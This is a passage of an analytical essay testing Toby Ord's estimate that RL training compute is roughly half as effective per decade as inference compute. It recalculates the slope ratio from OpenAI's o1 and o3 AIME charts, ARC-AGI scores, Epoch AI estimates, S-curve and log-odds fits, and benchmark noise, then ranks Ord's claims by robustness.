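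However, a model may use fewer tokens because its developers trained it to be brief, rather than because it had more RL. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Even if we knew GPT-5's RL compute, we would still need to separate the effect of that compute from the effects of a new base model and a deliberate effort to shorten its answers.

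### Inference slopes on other tests

The evidence for the inference slope is broader, because anyone with access to a model can vary the length of its reasoning and count the tokens. Ord calls a rise in score from 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference "pretty typical", especially on benchmarks that need a lot of reasoning.

Ord's closest match is Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice exam written to resemble the real one. The data come from Epoch AI, not from the model's developer, and the horizontal axis is in tokens. The model's score rises by almost exactly 30 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Ord's essay reports a gain of 45 points from answers up to 30 times longer, which also works out to about 30 points per tenfold increase.

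Ord's figures for the same model give shallower slopes on the other two benchmarks in that essay, with about 19 points per decade on the hardest MATH problems and less than 15 on GPQA Diamond.

Ord's other example is the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. He draws a line with the required slope over ARC Prize's chart of OpenAI models and finds that families of models roughly follow it. ARC Prize's published scores allow a rough check:

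| Model | Low setting | Medium setting | Increase in cost per task | Slope, points per decade of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21% | 42% | 4.6 times | About 32 |
| o3 | 41% | 53% | 2.1 times | About 38 |

These slopes support Ord, but each rests on only two settings, and the costs come from ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. At the medium setting, o3 returned no answer on seven of the 100 puzzles. ARC Prize scored those as wrong, so o3's true slope could be steeper.

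The high setting should have shown whether the line continues, but o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for ARC Prize to include the result on its leaderboard. It got 82% of those right, but the puzzles it answered were probably easier than average, so that figure is likely too high for the full set. When o3 solved a puzzle at both the medium and high settings, it consistently used more tokens at the high setting to reach the same answer.

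An earlier result suggests that the line flattens. The December preview of o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 with limited compute and 88% when ARC Prize lifted the limits. If each tenfold increase in compute added 30 points, a 12-point gain would take only 2.5 times as much compute. ARC Prize says the second run used "unrestricted test-time resources", which sounds like far more. The scores of the ByteDance model that checked and revised its own programs flattened in the same way.

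Ord acknowledges that some combinations of model, method and benchmark level off below 80% or have a different slope, often a worse one. So 30 points per decade is a reasonable figure for AIME-style problems in the middle of the range, but not a general property of reasoning models.

A shallower inference slope on GPQA Diamond does not necessarily mean a lower *r* there, because the training slope may be shallower too. Ord knows of no RL training curves from OpenAI for benchmarks other than AIME, so the evidence for the ratio, which requires both slopes, comes only from AIME.

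ARC Prize's data are also relevant to the suggestion that OpenAI made the original inference chart by grouping answers by length. In ARC Prize's tests, answers that took more tokens were more often wrong, because the model spends longer on puzzles it finds hard. If the same is true of AIME, pooling the answers to all questions and sorting them by length would show accuracy falling as length increases. OpenAI would have had to sort the answers to each question separately, or change the thinking time in some other way, to get a rising line.

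### Epoch AI's estimate in pre-training compute

In August 2025, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI split the gains evenly between RL and longer thinking. They measured the gains by how much more pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same score, whereas Ord counted percentage points.

Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of a family of ordinary models, such as the GPT series, against their training compute. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divides that by the training compute of the ordinary model the reasoning model probably came from. For o1 on GPQA Diamond, the result is about nine. Across models and benchmarks, the estimates range from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10.

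The even split for Claude Sonnet 3.7 applies to these multipliers, so a tenfold gain would be about 3.2 times from reasoning training multiplied by 3.2 times from longer thinking. Epoch AI calls its estimates "highly uncertain" because they depend on few models and on a guess about which model Sonnet 3.7 came from.

This split and Ord's both show how much of a past improvement came with longer answers. Neither gives a value for *r*, because neither uses the amount of RL compute, which Anthropic has not published. An even split would be consistent with either very efficient or very inefficient RL training.

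The estimate offers another rough check on Ord's conversion between inference and pre-training. Extended thinking made Sonnet 3.7's output 10 to 20 times longer. If that had the same effect as 3.2 times more pre-training, the same gain takes about 2 to 2.6 times as many orders of magnitude of inference as of pre-training. Ord used 1.5, and the uncertainty is large enough to cover both figures.

### The shape of a training curve

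A single slope is a fair summary only if the line is straight. Researchers outside OpenAI have published RL curves with numbers on the compute axis, and some of those curves bend sharply.

The largest published set comes from Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They fit each training run with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

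Here *C* is RL compute, *R*₀ is the starting accuracy and *A* is the ceiling. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* controls how abruptly the curve climbs. The accuracy figures are for 1,000 mathematics problems held back from training.

The table uses their fitted values for two runs of the same 8-billion-parameter model. It shows how much of the total gain, from *R*₀ to *A*, comes from each doubling of RL compute. If the curves were straight lines on a logarithmic axis, every figure in a column would be the same.

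| RL compute, GPU-hours | Batches of 768 answers | Batches of 2,048 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 32% | 10% |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 20% | 22% |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 7% | 29% |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | – | 20% |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | – | 9% |

In the first run, the slope falls by more than three-quarters while compute grows less than tenfold. In the second, it roughly triples and then falls back. Measurements of *r* for this model could therefore differ greatly depending on the batch size and which part of the run they cover.

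o1's curve is much more gradual. An S-curve from 0% to 100% that passes through 33% and 66% two decades apart has a *B* of about 0.3, and the o3 launch chart gives nearly the same value. The two runs in the table have a *B* of 1.9 and 1.7, so they climb about six times more abruptly. One possible reason is that Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on a fixed set of about 53,000 problems. If OpenAI kept adding harder problems or changing its settings, its long straight line could be several shorter S-curves joined together. In that case the slope would reflect how quickly OpenAI improved its training as well as how much compute it used.

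Extrapolation is risky for the same reason. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of their longest run, and it predicted an eventual accuracy of 100%. The run levelled off near 65%, close to the S-curve's prediction of 64.5%. Ord's extension of o1's line to 80% has held up better, since o3 reached 88% at about the same slope, though OpenAI also made other changes along the way.

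The slope also depends on the training method. Epoch AI points out that the best method in Khatri and colleagues' study had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. Doubling o1's training slope without changing its inference slope would reduce *r* from 1.8 to 0.9. Part of the difference between the two methods' slopes reflects a poor baseline, because the GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many answers ran past the length limit. The experiments were also far smaller than OpenAI's. Still, Epoch AI seems right that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a tiny part of the training budget, so the slopes from 2024 may be a poor guide to later models.

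Results also depend on the model that RL starts from. In Khatri and colleagues' study, a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, beat the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that accuracy grows faster with RL compute when a model has seen more pre-training data, and slightly faster when the model is larger. If o3 had a better base model than o1, part of its progress along the RL axis may be due to pre-training.

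### Charts from other developers

Two developers have published RL curves that they describe as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of training brings the same gain. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) shows accuracy on AIME 2025 rising during RL, with each point averaged over three neighbouring checkpoints. The run lasted thousands of steps and began without any examples of reasoning, and the finished model scored 97.0%. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows log-linear gains on its training problems and smooth improvement on problems the model had not seen.

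These curves are evidence that OpenAI's straight line was not a fluke, but they do not give a second measurement of *r*. Like OpenAI, Meta has separate charts for RL and test-time reasoning, but it measures RL in steps, not compute.

Meta penalised long thinking during Muse Spark's RL training. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again to improve further. The growth rate *g* was therefore positive, then negative, then positive again, so even if accuracy had risen in a straight line, the reasons for the rise would have changed twice.

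Ord argues indirectly that none of the other leading companies can be getting notably better returns from RL, because their base models and reasoning models perform about as well as OpenAI's. This would follow if all the companies had used similar amounts of RL compute, but a company with a steeper slope could have reached the same score with less.

Public estimates of RL compute vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that the RL stage took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 10²³ for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, though both models have benchmark scores comparable to o1's. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning also scored well with less than 10²⁰. Training on examples of reasoning gave the Nvidia and Microsoft models a head start, so their lower RL compute isn't evidence that their developers found a steeper slope. But the estimates show that similar scores don't imply similar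 amounts of RL compute, or similar improvements from it.

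## How much does the ratio move under other reasonable readings?

The slope ratio *r* is between about 1.65 and 2.02, depending on which published scores and which accuracy scale a reader uses. Ord's headline figures are powers of ten with *r* in the exponent, so even within this fairly narrow range, his 10,000 could be anything from 2,000 to 11,000.

### Recalculating from the endpoints

Ord's endpoints, 20% to 80% for inference and 33% to 66% for training over two decades each, give

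*r* = (60 / 2) / (33 / 2) = 30 / 16.5 = 1.82

A hundredfold increase in inference compute is two orders of magnitude. With *r* = 1.82, matching its effect takes 2 × 1.82 = 3.64 orders of magnitude more RL compute, or a factor of about 4,300. Rounding *r* to 1.8 first would give about 4,000.

Two other published numbers could each replace an endpoint. The o3 launch chart gives a training slope of 15.5, which raises *r* to 1.94. OpenAI also reports 74.4% for o1 at its maximal setting. If the inference line ended there instead of at 80%, its slope would be 27.2 and *r* would be 1.65.

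| Reading | Inference slope | Training slope | *r* | RL compute to match 100 times more inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's rounded ratio | – | – | 2 | 10,000 times |
| Ord's endpoints | 30 | 16.5 | 1.82 | 4,300 times |
| Training slope from the o3 chart | 30 | 15.5 | 1.94 | 7,400 times |
| Inference line ending at 74.4% | 27.2 | 16.5 | 1.65 | 2,000 times |
| Both changes | 27.2 | 15.5 | 1.75 | 3,200 times |

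The 74.4% reading is probably too low, because it would mean that Ord misread the top dot by more than five points, a large error for an axis with printed numbers. If the chart instead uses different exam papers from the published score, the bottom of the line might be too high by a similar amount, and the slope would hardly change.

Ordinary reading errors matter almost as much. If each of Ord's four endpoints were off by one point, *r* could be as low as 58 / 35, or 1.66, or as high as 62 / 31, which is exactly 2. The matching factor would then be between about 2,100 and 10,000. Ord's round number is therefore within the error of his readings, though at the top of the range.

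### Small errors in an exponent

The last column of the table follows from one formula:

matching factor = 10^(2*r*)

An *r* of 1.5 gives 1,000, an *r* of 2 gives 10,000 and an *r* of 2.5 gives 100,000. Every 0.1 added to *r* multiplies the answer by about 1.6.

The exponent contains a 2 because the comparison covers a hundredfold increase in inference compute. Over smaller increases, the same uncertainty in *r* matters little. Ten times more RL compute is worth 4.0 times more inference compute if *r* is 1.65, and 3.1 times more if *r* is 2.02. A developer deciding on its next tenfold increase in RL compute would plan much the same way with either value.

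The claim that a GPT-sized gain needs 1,000,000 times more RL compute is more fragile, because Ord equates such a gain with three decades of inference. The formula becomes 10^(3*r*):

| *r* | RL compute for a GPT-sized gain |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32,000 times |
| 1.65 | 88,000 times |
| 1.82 | 280,000 times |
| 1.94 | 640,000 times |
| 2 | 1,000,000 times |
| 2.5 | 32,000,000 times |

The 3 is uncertain. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an earlier essay by Ord, draws on the same two studies but gives a range. It says one order of magnitude of inference often improves performance as much as 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude of pre-training. A GPT generation is two orders of magnitude of pre-training, so matching it would take two to four orders of magnitude of inference. The later figure of three is the middle of that range.

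With *r* fixed at 2, the ratio is 10,000 if the range is two decades and 100 million if it is four. The exponent is *r* times the number of decades, so uncertainty in *r* widens the spread further. An *r* of 1.65 with two decades gives about 2,000, and an *r* of 2.02 with four gives about 120 million.

### Measuring accuracy in log-odds

A percentage scale might understate one of the slopes. Accuracy can't pass 100%, so going from 90% to 95% may be a larger improvement than going from 50% to 55%. If one chart covered more of the flat part of an S-curve than the other, its slope would look too shallow for reasons unrelated to the type of compute.

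Log-odds correct for this. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

An accuracy of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. An accuracy of 80% has odds of 4, and 20% has odds of ¼. The log-odds scale has no upper or lower limit, and a logistic S-curve running from 0% to 100% becomes a straight line on it.

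On the inference chart, the odds rise from ¼ to 4, a factor of 16 over a hundredfold increase in compute, so each tenfold increase in inference compute multiplies the odds by 4. On the training chart, the odds rise from 0.49 to 1.94, a factor of 3.9, so each tenfold increase in RL compute roughly doubles them. Quadrupling is doubling twice, so *r* is about 2. The o3 chart runs from 26% to 88%, and its odds grow by a factor of 2.14 for each tenfold increase in compute.

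| Training data | Log-odds per decade, inference | Log-odds per decade, training | *r* in log-odds | *r* in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 chart | 1.39 | 0.69 | 2.02 | 1.82 |
| o3 chart | 1.39 | 0.76 | 1.83 | 1.94 |

Switching from percentage points to log-odds moves the two estimates in opposite directions. The o1 training dots all lie between 33% and 66%, where an S-curve is steepest, so percentage points made the training line look relatively steep. The o3 chart reaches 88%, where the curve has begun to flatten, so log-odds count its gains there as larger. Neither correction brings *r* close to 1, so curvature near 0% and 100% can't by itself explain the gap between the lines.

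Log-odds assume a ceiling of 100%. The method also works with a lower ceiling if 1 − *p* is replaced by the distance from *p* to that ceiling. A ceiling of 90% on both o1 charts would give an *r* of 2.1.

### Beyond the last dot

Between 33% and 66%, the straight line and the S-curve through Ord's endpoints never differ by more than 0.3 points. No reader could tell them apart on the training chart. They separate only outside it:

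| RL compute | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the first dot's | 16.5% | 20% |
| 10 times the last dot's | 82.5% | 79% |
| 100 times the last dot's | 99% | 88% |
| 1,000 times the last dot's | Over 100% | 94% |

On the S-curve that Ord assumes, going from 20% to 80% takes about 11,000 times more compute, which is close to his rounded figure of 10,000. The inference line becomes impossible sooner if it is straight, because it would pass 100% with less than five times more compute than at its last dot. With ten times more, the S-curve would be at 94%.

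The o3 chart doesn't show which shape is right. It ends at 88%, at about ten times o1's RL compute, but it is about eight points higher than the older chart where the two overlap. Subtracting those eight points leaves 80%, which is close to both predictions.

Cheng and colleagues had the same problem with their own data. They fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and the fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued the runs to step 350, almost doubling the compute. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, but when the same model was trained on mathematics and programming, its scores levelled off and the straight line increasingly overestimated them.

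Researchers have mostly tested such forecasts over short ranges of compute. The longest extrapolation that Khatri and colleagues checked went from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000, a factor of 2.8. Extending o1's training line up to 80% means going to about 7 times the compute at the last dot, and extending it down to 20% means going to about a sixth of the compute at the first.

Even a log-odds plot may not stay straight. In his Hex experiments, Jones measured strength in Elo, which is a log-odds scale because a fixed rating gap between two players corresponds to fixed odds of winning. Each network's rating still followed an S-curve during training, eventually reaching a plateau, and ratings also followed an S-curve as the search before each move grew.

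### Noise from thirty questions

A score on a short exam is partly luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for a test with one attempt per question:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of questions. About a third of scores differ from the true value by more than one standard error. For a year's 30 AIME questions, the standard error is largest at 50% accuracy, at 9.1 points, and falls to 7.3 points at 20% or 80%.

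This formula combines two kinds of luck. A model may solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next, and the exam may happen to contain questions that suit the model. Repeated attempts reduce only the first kind. Miller works through an example in which the model's chances of success on different questions are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. On 30 such questions, the error would fall from 9.1 points with one attempt each to 5.9 with eight, but no number of attempts would bring it below 5.3.

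Luck in the attempts is the more obvious threat to the slope of a single chart, because it can push one dot up and the next one down. In the same example, it contributes 7.5 points with one attempt per question, 2.6 with eight and 0.9 with 64. Measurements on AIME 2024 are slightly lower. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) made 128 attempts at each question, split them into 16 sets of eight and found a standard deviation of 2.0 points between the sets. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) found 0.7 to 1.2 points with 32 attempts per question.

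Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) report much larger swings in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They ran nine small models 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Independent attempts at 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation much above 9 points, so the 15-point figure may be the gap between the best and worst runs. Their advice to average over at least ten runs is sound either way.

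The table shows how this noise would affect *r* if a reader used only the first and last dots of each chart. The ranges cover one standard error in each direction.

| Attempts per question | Noise per dot | *r* | RL compute to match 100 times more inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 points | 1.2 to 2.5 | 200 to 90,000 times |
| 8 | 2.6 points | 1.6 to 2.1 | 1,500 to 13,000 times |
| 64 | 0.9 points | 1.7 to 1.9 | 3,000 to 6,300 times |

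With ten evenly spaced dots per chart, fitting a line through all of them would reduce the error in each slope by about 30%.

OpenAI has not published the number of attempts, but the first row is unlikely. With 7.5 points of noise, the dots would scatter visibly, but OpenAI's form a nearly straight line. The published score of 74.4% also doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions out of 30, so OpenAI must have averaged it over several attempts. It generated at least 64 answers per question for its majority votes, and may well have used a similar number for the charts.

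### The same questions in both charts

Luck in the choice of questions, by contrast, can shift both lines without changing either slope. If an exam happens to be easy, every dot on both charts is too high. Miller recommends comparing models on the same questions because the error they share cancels out of the difference between their scores. In one of his examples, where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the difference by a third. Scores from successive checkpoints of one model should be more strongly correlated than that, since the checkpoints should tend to miss the same questions.

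The smoothness of a chart doesn't show how large this second kind of luck is. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that every point on a training curve comes from the same questions, so the curve shows only the noise in the answers. A perfectly smooth curve could still have a slope peculiar to its 30 questions.

In Wang's data, when two models were compared on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of the single-attempt error. It was about a sixth of the single-attempt error for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on programming tasks. If AIME were similar, the choice of questions would add roughly 2 to 5 points of uncertainty to the training chart's 33-point rise, however many attempts OpenAI averaged.

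Whether that changes *r* depends on which questions each kind of compute helps with. If half of the exam consisted of questions that o1 always solved or never solved, both lines would be flatter than on an exam without such questions, but by about the same proportion, so *r* would stay about the same.

If training and thinking time helped with different questions, *r* would depend on the exam's mix of questions. Longer thinking might mainly help with problems that have many cases to work through, while training might mainly help with problems that need an unfamiliar trick. An exam with more of the second kind would have a steeper training line and a lower *r*. On a 30-question exam, one question that goes from never solved to always solved over the course of training accounts for 3.3 points, a tenth of the whole rise. Adding one such question to the training chart alone would lower *r* to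 1.65 and the matching factor to about 2,000. Removing one would raise *r* to 2.02 and the matching factor to about 11,000.

The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), from Microsoft, describes large variation in performance between different years' AIME exams. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that small models trained with RL did significantly worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, a drop they compare to overfitting. If o1's gains from training carried over less well to a new exam than its gains from thinking, *r* would be higher there. A training rise one-fifth smaller, with the inference line unchanged, would give an *r* of 2.3 and a matching factor of about 35,000. Nobody outside OpenAI can test this for o1, because it would require the old checkpoints.

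### Ranking the claims

In a reply to a reader, Ord treated a tenfold increase in RL compute as half as effective as a tenfold increase in inference compute, even with token use held fixed. That claim, which is among those listed below, doesn't follow from *r*. It holds only if o1's answers lengthened during training by about 12% for each tenfold increase in RL compute. If they lengthened by 78% instead, matching 100 times more inference compute at a fixed answer length would require almost five million times more RL compute.

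The table ranks the claims from most to least robust. The ranges come from the recalculations above, without correcting for what the compute axes count. The more plausible corrections would widen the range of *r* to about 1.5 to 2.1.

| Rank | Claim | Range | How well it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The training line is shallower than the inference line, as plotted | *r* is above 1 on every reading | Very well. The two rises differ by 27 points, about five standard errors with eight attempts per question. |
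| 2 | *r* is near 2 | 1.65 to 2.02 | Well, for OpenAI's 2024 models on AIME. Another exam could give a different value. |
| 3 | RL needs 10,000 times more compute where inference needs 100 | 2,000 to 11,000 times | As a rough order of magnitude. The figure is near the top of its range. |
| 4 | RL at a fixed reasoning length is worth half as much per decade as inference | From nothing to 55% as much | Poorly. It needs answers that hardly lengthened during training, and OpenAI has not published their length. |
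| 5 | A GPT-sized gain needs 1,000,000 times more RL compute | 2,000 to 120,000,000 times | Very poorly. It multiplies an uncertain *r* by an uncertain conversion from other systems, then uses the product as an exponent. |
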